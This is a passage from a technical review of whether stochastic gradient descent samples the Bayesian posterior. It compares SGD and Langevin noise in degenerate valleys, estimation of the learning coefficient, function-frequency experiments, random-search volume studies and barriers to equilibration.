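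Their other measurements also point to overshooting. Increasing $w_0$ made escapes more common, although it raises the barrier in proportion to $w_0^6$ as well as sharpening the minimum. In a process governed by a Gibbs distribution, a higher barrier would make escapes rarer. Escapes also required a learning rate above roughly 0.007, while the batch size, which sets the strength of the noise, had only a small effect.

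In a loss with two flat wells, no run that started in the less degenerate well left it, with or without momentum. More runs ended in the more degenerate well, but only because it is broader and more runs started there. The posterior, by contrast, moves entirely to that well as the number of examples grows.

In each valley, 1,000 runs started at random points on the line $w_1 = 0$ and continued for about 5,000 steps. The loss is at its minimum everywhere on this line, so no barrier separates any point on it from the origin. In the curved valley, the runs zigzagged across the line and drifted towards the origin, but they slowed as they approached it and had not reached it by the end. In the flat valley, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, the runs' distance from the origin did not change.

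### Noise that vanishes with the curvature

The gradient of the loss on one example explains the difference between the valleys. For input $x$ and target $y$, the loss is $\tfrac12(y - Qx)^2$, and its gradient is $-x(y-Qx)\nabla Q$. On the valley floor $Q = 0$, which leaves $-xy\,\nabla Q$. Averaging over unit-variance data gives

$$C = \nabla Q\,\nabla Q^\top = A.$$

The noise covariance therefore equals the Hessian at these minima, as it does for any model that describes its data well. Neither $\nabla Q$ nor the gradient on any single example has a component along a flat direction, so no batch can push the weights that way.

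In the curved valley, $\nabla Q = (w_2^2, 0)$ on the floor, so batches keep kicking the weights sideways. Away from the floor the loss slopes towards the origin as well as back towards the line. Because the noise equals the curvature, the sideways variance is $\eta/(2B)$ everywhere along the valley, and averaging the slope over it gives a drift towards the origin of about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{B}\,w_2^3 \quad\text{per step}.$$

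The drift is proportional to the cube of the distance, so each halving of the distance takes four times as many steps as the one before. In the flat valley, $\nabla Q = 0$ everywhere on the floor, so SGD gets no sideways kicks there and nothing moves it along the valley.

How far this applies to real networks depends on why a direction is flat. If moving along it leaves the network's function unchanged, every example's gradient along it is zero, whatever the data. If the loss does rise, but more slowly than a quadratic, as $w^4$ does, the argument holds only if the model describes the data well. Otherwise, the examples' gradients can cancel on average but not within each batch, and SGD would keep moving. Corlouer and Macé prove that noise is proportional to curvature only for models that are linear in their inputs, and note that large language models rarely reach a minimum in training.

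SGD can also be attracted to sets of weights where its noise vanishes. Suppose the noise near such a set is proportional to the distance from it, so that each step multiplies the distance by $1+\delta$ or $1-\delta$ with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by $1-\delta^2$, so the typical distance shrinks even though the average step is zero. This shrinkage is proportional to $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while a gradient pushing the weights away acts in proportion to $\eta$, so the shrinkage can exceed the gradient's push when the learning rate is large enough. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports this kind of attraction in deep networks, where SGD often collapses to simpler subnetworks in which some neurons vanish or duplicate others.

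Noise-driven attraction is the kind of mechanism that the sceptical post found missing, but it differs from posterior sampling. The posterior gives more probability to weights with more volume around them, whereas noise-driven attraction pulls SGD towards weights where its noise disappears. Simple subnetworks often meet both conditions, but one can hold without the other. In the flat valley, SGD's noise vanishes all along the floor, including where the posterior puts less and less probability.

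### Langevin noise in the same valleys

Uniform noise never vanishes, and it moves the weights along a valley quite differently. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies Langevin dynamics that starts at zero loss, in the limit of low temperature, where the process can't move far from the zero-loss set. His main example is

$$V = x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2},$$

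whose zero-loss set consists of the two coordinate axes. Suppose the process is on the $x_1$-axis, away from the origin. Then $x_2$ fluctuates quickly across the valley while $x_1$ moves slowly along it. At temperature $T$, the fluctuations in $x_2$ keep the average of $V/T$ at $1/(2k_2)$, whatever the value of $x_1$. The slope of $V$ along the axis is $2k_1V/x_1$. Combining the two, and measuring time so that the noise has constant strength, gives

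$$dx_1 \approx -\frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\frac{1}{x_1}\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW.$$

The loss is zero all along the axis, but the process is still pulled towards the origin because the valley is wider there and the noise can reach more low-loss weights. If $k_1 > k_2$, the process reaches the origin, moves onto the more degenerate $x_2$-axis and stays on it. If $k_1 = k_2$, it stops at the origin, where the multiplicity is higher.

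Near their floors, Corlouer and Macé's curved and flat valleys have the same form, with $w_2$ as the slow weight. The formula gives a pull toward the origin of $2/w_2$ in the curved valley and $1/w_2$ in the flat one. Both pulls grow without limit near the origin, so Langevin dynamics should reach it in either valley. SGD's pull fades as $w_2^3$ in the curved valley and is absent in the flat one. Both processes therefore drift toward the origin in the curved valley, but Langevin dynamics speeds up as it approaches while SGD slows down.

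For general analytic losses, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into regions according to $\lambda$ and $m$ and derives a candidate for the motion within each. The process moves into successively more singular regions and, at least heuristically, doesn't return. This is consistent with the posterior, which gives more weight to regions with lower $\lambda$. He hasn't proved that the low-temperature process converges to this motion, or that the motions in different regions join into a single process. The theory also doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, because their losses are not analytic. Nor do his methods immediately cover noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, which he singles out as an important case. SGD has this kind of noise in both valleys.

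He also studies the loss on a fixed dataset as the learning rate shrinks, while singular learning theory describes the expected loss on new data as the dataset grows. The two losses can have different degenerate points.

### Valleys that never end

Uniform noise raises another problem when a valley has infinite length. For the network $uvx$ with loss $(uv-1)^2/2$, use the product $w = uv$ and the imbalance $a = \tfrac12\log|u/v|$ as coordinates. Since $du\,dv = dw\,da$, the total weight of the Gibbs distribution is proportional to

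$$\int e^{-(w-1)^2/2T}\,dw \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} da,$$

and the second integral is infinite. No Gibbs distribution exists, so Langevin dynamics without weight decay has no stationary distribution to reach, and the weights spread out along the valley forever. In Bayesian terms, a flat prior over all the weights doesn't give a proper posterior. A Gaussian prior, or weight decay of any fixed strength, solves the problem by making very large weights improbable.

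The network's function can settle into a stable distribution even while its weights keep drifting. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) proves this for diagonal networks, in which each output coefficient is a product of separate weights, if the loss is convex in those coefficients and rises without limit as they grow. For the network $uvx$, the distribution of the product $uv$ approaches the Gibbs distribution in $uv$ while $u$ and $v$ keep drifting apart. After time $t$, the weights are distributed roughly as if the network had weight decay of strength $1/(2t)$. Under mild conditions on the starting weights, the remaining error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\log t}$. Halving that bound requires increasing the training time from $t$ to $t^4$.

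A stationary distribution over functions therefore doesn't require one over weights. But the function it favours may be useless. In a ReLU network with at least two hidden layers, a layer outputs zero for every input if all its incoming weights are negative and it receives only positive or zero signals. Small changes to any of the weights leave the output at zero, so these dead networks fill a full-dimensional region of weight space, whose volume grows as a power of the largest allowed weight. In the constant-width networks that Portilheiro and colleagues analyse, the volume available to a typical working function grows only logarithmically. In what they call neural heat death, the Gibbs distribution puts all its probability on the zero function as weight decay goes to zero at a fixed temperature. They prove that this happens if scaling up any other function raises the loss without limit.

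They also simulated it in a ReLU network with three hidden layers, using 512 runs at temperature 0.2. Without weight decay, the probability of zero output rose towards one and the loss also rose, so this kind of training produces a useful network only if it stops well before its long-run limit. With weight decay, the share of networks with zero output matched the Gibbs prediction.

Plain SGD moves the other way along the hyperbola. Let $g$ be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product $uv$. One step changes $u$ to $u - \eta g v$ and $v$ to $v - \eta g u$, so

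$$u^2 - v^2 \;\to\; (1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2 - v^2).$$

As long as $\eta|g|$ is less than $\sqrt2$, every step with a non-zero gradient makes the two weights more equal in size. Langevin noise spreads the imbalance without limit, while mini-batch noise shrinks it until the weights balance or the gradients vanish. The two methods can reach very different weights even when they learn the same function.

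### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker nevertheless derive a tempered posterior for SGD. They picture the low-loss weights as pores in a rock, through which training diffuses. Ordinary diffusion takes a particle a distance proportional to $t^{1/2}$ in time $t$. Dead ends and narrow channels slow it down, and the distance becomes proportional to

$$t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

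where the spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how fast the process reaches new weights. A diffusion coefficient $D$ follows from this exponent and a length scale $\xi$, over which the theory averages the details of the surface. Where $D$ is roughly constant, and in suitable units of time, the steady state is $e^{-L/D}$. This is the posterior at a temperature that depends on how easily SGD can move around the region.

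They fitted the displacement law to several networks late in training. Small language models had exponents between 0.32 and 0.49, below the 0.5 of ordinary diffusion, and the fits were good. Image classifiers had exponents of 0.004 or less, which means they hardly moved. These fits support slow movement, but they don't test the role of $\lambda$. They measured the exponent, estimated $\lambda$ separately and then chose $d_s$ to make the formula hold, so a different $\lambda$ would have fitted equally well with a different $d_s$.

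The step from slow diffusion to a tempered posterior depends on $D$ being a single number. The proof starts from a diffusion matrix proportional to the Hessian, $\tfrac{\eta}{B}A$, and shows that it comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity when $\eta/B$ is small enough. But the distance shrinks only because the whole matrix shrinks toward zero. The ratios between directions stay the same, so the stationary distribution gets no closer to a tempered posterior.

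The direct test used a toy classification task, with 512 points forming two interlocking crescent moons. 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units were trained from different random weights for 200 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01 and with batches of 128. Runs that had not converged were discarded, and the remaining solutions were grouped into clusters to compare how often SGD and SGLD landed in each. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After SGD's frequencies were adjusted for tempering, the two sets of frequencies nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

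That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The adjustment depends on $\xi$, which the authors set to 0.5 after checking which values best fitted SGD's frequencies. They describe their formula for $D$ as a scaling law rather than an exact relation, so the theory doesn't supply the missing constant. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest estimated $\lambda$, and ran it at a learning rate of 0.00001. SGLD may have had little chance to move between clusters, in which case its frequencies partly reflect where it started. A stronger test would fix $\xi$ on one task and predict the frequencies on another, using a sampler whose starting points are chosen independently of SGD.

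Finally, the theory assumes that a steady state exists. Hennick and De Baerdemacker add the condition "if it exists" in their ICLR 2026 abstract. In the paper, they leave open how long SGD takes to reach equilibrium and whether it settles into a nonequilibrium steady state instead.

### Measuring λ without assuming that SGD samples the posterior

Researchers routinely estimate $\lambda$ for trained networks, and the estimate doesn't depend on how SGD distributes its solutions. They run a separate sampler, usually a form of SGLD, near the trained weights $\theta^*$. It samples from an artificial posterior with a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta^*$, which keeps the sampler close. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call this the local Bayesian model of the network.

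The volume law tells us what to measure. At temperature $T$, the excess loss $\epsilon$ has a density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-\epsilon/T}$, and its mean is $\lambda T$. For a non-degenerate minimum, this is the equipartition rule of $T/2$ per direction. Dividing the average excess loss by the temperature gives the estimator

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\langle L(\theta)\rangle - L(\theta^*)}{T}, \qquad T = \frac{\log N}{N}.$$

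The experimenter sets this temperature, which is about nine times the posterior's for 10,000 examples. SGD only supplies the point $\theta^*$, and one could measure $\lambda$ in the same way for a network trained by any other method or built by hand. The theory requires $\theta^*$ to be a local minimum. If training stopped on a slope, the sampler could reach lower losses nearby and even produce a negative estimate of $\lambda$.

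Flat directions make it harder to guarantee that the local sampler works. For a loss of $w^4$, one gradient step takes $w$ to $w(1-4\eta w^2)$. At any learning rate, a large enough $w$ overshoots the minimum by more at each step, so the basic Langevin algorithm can diverge. *From Global to Local* shows that deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, have the same problem because their loss is a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers.

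Deep linear networks are also useful for testing samplers, because their exact learning coefficients $\lambda$ are known. *From Global to Local* compares five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that gives each weight its own step size, based on the recent size of its gradients. Nobody has yet explained why the samplers recovered useful information about the local geometry even though they lack convergence guarantees. They may be less accurate on other networks, for which the true $\lambda$ is generally unknown.

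Hitchcock and colleagues tested whether a local posterior can predict anything about ordinary training. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16-by-16 grids in which a chain of occupied cells always connected the bottom to the top. They then sampled from the local posterior around the trained weights to measure how the loss responded to changes in the density of occupied cells, and predicted that sparser grids would make the connection rule easier to learn. They retrained the network on different mixtures of grids, and it learned the rule faster when sparse grids were more common. The prediction required an adequate sampler around the trained weights, but didn't require training to have drawn those weights from the posterior.

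## Do trained networks find functions as often as the posterior predicts?

Measuring how often training produces a particular network requires training many networks from fresh random weights and counting the results, because the local posterior around one trained network doesn't contain this information. No two runs end at the same weights, so Mingard and colleagues counted functions, identifying each one by the labels it gives to a small test set. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of the claim that many early-stopped runs follow the posterior. The most common functions appeared about as often as the posterior predicted, usually to within a factor of ten.

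### Counting functions

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used SGD to train a million fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They recorded which function each network computed. With 100 test images, $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions fit the training data.

They couldn't sample the posterior by drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 images, so they used an approximation for wide networks. Each output of a wide random network is a sum of many small random contributions, so its outputs on any set of inputs are close to jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on the architecture. This approximation is called a Gaussian process, and conditioning it on training data takes only matrix algebra. They treated the labels as targets of +1 and −1, drew a million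 samples from the posterior over the outputs, and took the sign of each output as its label.

The average probability of a function that fits the training data is $10^{-30}$. Yet the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and posterior sampling. Networks trained with SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, against 1.61% for the posterior samples.

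Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), an LSTM (a network for sequences) on film reviews, and a smaller network on radar readings of the ionosphere. They also tried Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, four optimizers related to SGD. Every task had two classes and at most 100 test items in the main comparisons. For one convolutional network, training and the posterior both produced one particular function more than 99% of the time. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) had earlier reported similar agreement for two variants of SGD learning Boolean functions, along with some possible signs of divergence.

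The table shows four of the comparisons that used squared error. The last two columns measure how far the two samples overlap.

| Task | Test error, trained | Test error, posterior | Trained networks whose function is in the posterior sample | Posterior samples whose function training also found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
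| Ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The overlap depends partly on sample size. The film-review comparison used only 2,200 trained networks, so rare functions could easily be missing from one sample by chance.

Since most runs stopped as soon as they fitted the training data, convergence to a stationary distribution can't explain the agreement.

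### How demanding is the test?

Matching the posterior across $10^{30}$ functions is easier than it sounds. Mingard and colleagues found that networks misclassify different test images almost independently, so a function's probability is close to a product of 100 separate probabilities, one per image. Only a few images have error rates high enough to matter. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether the same few images have high error rates under both SGD and the posterior, and they say that this helps to explain the agreement.

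Two distributions can also agree within a factor of ten on the probability of each function and still have quite different error rates. Suppose five images are each misclassified independently, with probability 20% under the posterior and 30% under training, and the rest are always right. Training then makes 50% more mistakes. But the probability of the function with no errors is $0.8^5 = 0.33$ under the posterior and $0.7^5 = 0.17$ under training, a factor of only two. Even for the function that gets all five images wrong, the probabilities differ by a factor of less than eight.

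The agreement also depends on the choice of posterior. For squared error, Mingard and colleagues assumed a small noise variance of 0.002 in the targets, to imitate the low loss that SGD reaches. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they required a perfect fit to the training labels, which they describe as a low-temperature version of the loss. The agreement is therefore with a posterior that fits the training data perfectly or almost perfectly. This need not be the posterior at $T = 1/N$ for the loss that the networks minimised.

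Requiring a perfect fit also makes the posterior non-Gaussian, which meant the researchers had to approximate it with expectation propagation. This gave probabilities that were too low, so they multiplied them by a constant to make them add up to 1. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and about 115,000 for the film reviews. Rescaling can't create a correlation, because it shifts every point on a logarithmic plot by the same amount. Because of the rescaling, though, the cross-entropy results support agreement in relative probabilities much more than in absolute ones.

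Mingard and colleagues avoided both approximations in one experiment. They trained a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units to learn a Boolean function from 32 of its 128 possible inputs. They also drew random weights ten billion times and kept the networks that fitted the 32 examples, which gives exact posterior samples at finite width. The frequencies with which SGD found each function correlated with the posterior probabilities and were of similar size, although training with cross-entropy found the most likely function about twice as often as the posterior predicts. To get enough fits, they had to choose target functions that random weights produce fairly often. With such targets, one function is also most likely to dominate under both SGD and random sampling.

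### Where training departs from the posterior

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so any effect of the optimiser is a departure from it. With cross-entropy on MNIST and batches of 128, the average test error was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased Adam's error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches gave better results.

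Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is fair on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude. But they matter in practice, since Adagrad's networks made 2.6 times as many mistakes as RMSprop's. The posterior seems to explain most of why networks generalise at all, but it doesn't explain why one training method beats another.

Training for longer brought the two distributions closer. When Adam continued for 64 epochs after fitting the data, its error fell from 2.20% to about 1.7%, and its function probabilities scattered less around the posterior's. The paper suggests that longer training may bring the frequencies closer to a steady-state average, but it didn't test whether a steady state existed.

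The largest departure came from randomising 20% of the training labels, which made agreement much worse (last row of the table). The argument from basins of attraction predicts good agreement only when some functions have vastly more volume than others, and label noise makes the volumes less unequal. Almost all the posterior samples shared a function with some trained network, but three quarters of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. These overlaps should have been similar if the two distributions were the same, and chance can hardly explain so large a difference. Training evidently finds many functions that fit the corrupted labels but have very low posterior probability.

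Small training sets also weakened the match. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, only about 40% of the networks trained with Adagrad found a function that appeared in the posterior sample.

### How an unequilibrated run can be a posterior sample

Training can sample the posterior exactly in linear models, as the earlier two-weight example showed. Suppose the weights $a$ and $b$ start as independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and training has to bring their sum to 1. Training leaves the difference $a-b$ unchanged, so it keeps its prior distribution. The posterior gives the difference that same distribution, so the trained networks are exact posterior samples. Matthews and colleagues proved the general result in 2017 and called the method "sample-then-optimise".

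Noisy targets need extra randomness. Suppose one weight $w$ has a standard Gaussian prior and we observe $y$, which equals $w$ plus noise of variance 1. The posterior has mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$, but ordinary gradient descent on the squared error always ends at $w=y$. To get a posterior sample, draw $w_0$ from the prior and $\varepsilon$ from the noise distribution, and minimise

$$(w - y - \varepsilon)^2 + (w - w_0)^2.$$

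The minimum is at $(y+\varepsilon+w_0)/2$, which has the right mean and variance. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses SGD to solve problems of this form. SGD's own noise is not useful there, and the paper rearranges the loss to reduce it.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that the result of sample-then-optimise can also be written directly, as a draw from the prior plus the correction that the data require. This formula makes it easy to compare with a wide neural network.

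### Why the mechanism fails for wide networks

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that a sufficiently wide network behaves like a linear model under gradient descent, because its weights barely move. Mingard and colleagues cite this behaviour as a way to prove that gradient descent samples the posterior. But Lee and colleagues prove this sampling result only for networks where just the last layer is trained. If all the layers are trained, the outputs still follow a Gaussian process across random starts, but in general that process isn't the posterior of any probabilistic model.

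Let $f_0$ be the random function that the network computes before training, $X$ the training inputs and $Y$ their targets. Correcting a prior draw gives a posterior sample:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) - K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(f_0(X)-Y\big),$$

where $K$ is the covariance of the outputs of random networks. Gradient descent on squared error ends at the same expression with $K$ replaced by $\Theta$, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The two results agree if $\Theta$ is a multiple of $K$. Training only the last layer achieves this, and so does a network with no nonlinearity and no bias terms, but most networks don't meet the condition.

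A small change to the two-weight model shows what goes wrong. Let $a$ stand for the last layer's weights and $b$ for the changes that training makes to earlier layers. The value of $a$ still starts as a random draw $a_0$, but $b$ starts at zero because no changes have happened yet. Training keeps the difference at $a_0$ and ends at

$$a = \frac{1+a_0}{2},$$

which has mean $1/2$ and variance $s^2/4$. If the prior allows only $a$ to vary, the posterior puts $a$ at exactly 1. If the prior gives both quantities variance $s^2$, the posterior for $a$ has mean $1/2$ and variance $s^2/2$. The trained networks match neither, and their spread lies between the two.

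He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, traced the problem to this missing variance. They add a fixed random function to each network before training, which corresponds to drawing the initial $b$ at random. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is then an exact posterior sample under a prior with covariance $\Theta$. They also proved that ordinary ensembles give less cautious predictions than the corrected ones.

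Mingard and colleagues included the tangent-kernel limit in their MNIST comparison. SGD found every function that this limit produced, but those functions accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD-trained networks. Real SGD was closer to the Gaussian-process posterior than to the infinite-width theory of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the theory's infinitely small learning rate is responsible for the mismatch. Neither the linear theorem nor the wide-network theory explains the agreement they measured between SGD and the posterior, so the remaining explanation is the heuristic argument about basin sizes.

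### Does the real posterior predict well?

Other researchers have sampled the posterior of finite networks and examined its predictions. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) reported that "cold" posteriors, whose temperature is below the Bayesian value of $1/N$, predict better than the exact posterior. According to the blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), they also found that cold posteriors beat single trained networks.

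Comparing test losses could in principle show that SGD doesn't sample the posterior. If we average the probabilities that many networks assign to each label, the averaged prediction's loss can't be higher than the networks' average loss, because the negative logarithm is convex. So if networks trained with SGD had a lower average test loss than the exact posterior's averaged prediction, they couldn't be samples from that posterior.

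But this requires a reliable sampler. According to the blog post, Wenzel and colleagues used Langevin dynamics without the Metropolis correction, which rejects some moves to remove the error from finite step sizes, so it was hard to tell whether the poor predictions came from the posterior or the sampler. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) responded with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (also called hybrid Monte Carlo), which includes the correction. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reports that their high-quality samples for a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 showed no cold posterior effect.

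Much of the difference seems to come from data augmentation, in which training uses randomly altered copies of each image. Turning augmentation off in the original experiment eliminated the effect. A simple implementation counts each image once even though its copies carry extra information. If augmentation tripled the effective number of images, for example, the appropriate temperature would be $1/(3N)$, and sampling at $1/N$ would be three times too hot. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in a model that handled augmentation in a more principled way. Other proposed causes include poor priors and careful curation of benchmark datasets, which could make labels less noisy than the model assumes.

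*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior effect implies both a misspecified model and underfitting. If so, the temperature that gives the best predictions depends on how well the prior and likelihood suit the data, and better predictions from a cold posterior aren't by themselves evidence about what SGD samples.

### Finding networks without gradients

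The most literal way to sample the posterior is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data, a method called Guess and Check. Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried this and other gradient-free methods. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise because good solutions occupy more of weight space than bad ones.

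Random search can generalise for a simple reason. Let $p$ be the probability that random weights compute the target function exactly. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $N$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon N}$. Bad functions that survive the check therefore hold at most $e^{-\epsilon N}$ of the prior on average, while the target always survives and holds $p$. The target outweighs them once

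$$N > \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\epsilon}.$$

With $p = 10^{-20}$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, about 920 examples are enough. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses this type of argument to prove that typical networks that fit the training data generalise when a narrow network can compute the target. The result applies to posterior samples and doesn't depend on SGD.

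Random search needs an enormous number of guesses. If labels were coin tosses, a guess would fit 32 binary examples about once in four billion tries. Peleg and Hein (2024) used training sets no larger than this in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They compared random search with SGD runs of 60 epochs, keeping only the trained networks that fitted every example. SGD's networks generalised better, and making the networks wider improved SGD but not random search. They attributed the earlier favourable result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, using molecular-dynamics methods to estimate volumes with larger datasets. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume belonged to networks that generalised as well as SGD's or better.

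Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that dataset size explains the conflict. They object that Mingard and colleagues' wide-network approximation doesn't directly apply to practical networks, so they studied finite networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights. Each weight could be only +1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings.

Pakman and colleagues estimated these counts with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that changes a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running estimate $g$ of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability $\min(1, g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}})$, which favours rare combinations. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, and when the walk visits all combinations about equally often, $g$ is proportional to the true count.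 They used $g$ to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example. Their results for the smallest network on ten-class tasks were as follows.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random fitting network | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
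| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the advantage of full-batch training over randomly sampled networks that fit the training data fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' finding that training and the posterior agree better with more data.

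The trend is less clear if we count errors instead of percentage points. On MNIST, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With the deeper and wider networks, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. The gap between the random network and mini-batch training widened slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. The gradient-based runs used Adam with a special procedure for binary weights, so they don't test plain SGD. Two methods with equal accuracy could also still tend to find different functions.

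Theory suggests that a network's architecture matters as well as dataset size. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network in which a product of matrices has to reproduce the data. They prove that Guess and Check generalises better as the number of matrices grows, but not as the matrices get wider.

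## Why might training fail to reach equilibrium in practice?

If the training noise were Gaussian, constant, equally strong in every direction, and at the posterior's temperature of $1/N$, and weight decay kept the weights bounded, the posterior would be the stationary distribution. Training would eventually sample it, but on some loss surfaces this would take far longer than anyone could run a computer. On others, the network's outputs may settle early even though its weights keep changing.

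### Waiting to cross a barrier

Langevin dynamics crosses a barrier only when a run of random kicks happens to carry the weights all the way up. For a single weight, Kramers' formula gives the average wait as

$$\tau \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{ab}}\;e^{\Delta L/T},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the height of the barrier, $a$ is the curvature at the minimum and $b$ is the size of the downward curvature at the top. The exponential appears because the Gibbs density at the top is $e^{-\Delta L/T}$ times the density at the bottom, so the weights are hardly ever there.

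With 50,000 examples, a barrier of 0.001 in the mean loss multiplies the expected crossing time at the posterior's temperature by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. If both curvatures are 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, crossing takes about $3\times10^{24}$ steps, or roughly 100 billion years at a million steps per second. At ten times the posterior's temperature, the factor is only $e^5$ and crossing takes about 90,000 steps. A run of a million steps is expected to cross this barrier only if its temperature is at least seven times the posterior's. Doubling the number of examples $N$ at the same barrier height squares the exponential factor, so more data makes the wait longer.

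With many weights, the width of the pass matters as well as its height. Each direction that is flatter at the pass than at the minimum multiplies the crossing rate by the square root of the ratio of its curvature at the minimum to its curvature at the pass. If 500 directions are each 10% flatter at the pass, these factors multiply to about $e^{26}$, which cancels half the exponent in the example. A narrow pass lowers the rate. The loss along a path between two trained networks therefore doesn't determine how long Langevin dynamics would take to go from one to the other.

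Many general convergence proofs have the same exponential problem because they rely on the log-Sobolev constant of the Gibbs distribution, which bounds how fast the KL divergence from that distribution shrinks. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that this constant typically gets exponentially worse as the temperature falls. The resulting bound on convergence time can therefore be correct but longer than any training run.

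### A glass that stalls on flat ground

High barriers are not the only thing that can stop a system from equilibrating. The standard solvable example is the spherical $p$-spin model, a mathematical model of a glass. For $p=3$ it has $M$ variables $s_i$, restricted to a sphere by $\sum_i s_i^2 = M$, and an energy

$$E = -\sum_{i<j<k} J_{ijk}\,s_i s_j s_k,$$

where the couplings $J_{ijk}$ are fixed Gaussian random numbers with variance $3/M^2$. No arrangement of the variables satisfies all the couplings at once.

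One can find the temperature at which the model freezes by asking whether an equilibrium configuration ever forgets where it was. Let $q$ be the long-time correlation between a configuration and its later self, from 0 for complete forgetting to 1 for no change. For large $M$, a non-zero $q$ must satisfy

$$q(1-q) = \tfrac{2}{3}T^2.$$

The left side is never more than $1/4$, so a solution exists only for $T \le \sqrt{3/8} \approx 0.612$. This maximum temperature is the dynamical transition. Below it, the system stays correlated with its earlier states for a time that grows exponentially with $M$.

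Cugliandolo and Kurchan worked out in 1993 what happens when the model is suddenly cooled from a high temperature to below the transition. The energy falls ever more slowly and levels off above its equilibrium value. Cooling to zero temperature amounts to gradient descent from a random start. In that case the energy per variable approaches $-1.155$, while the lowest possible value is about $-1.172$.

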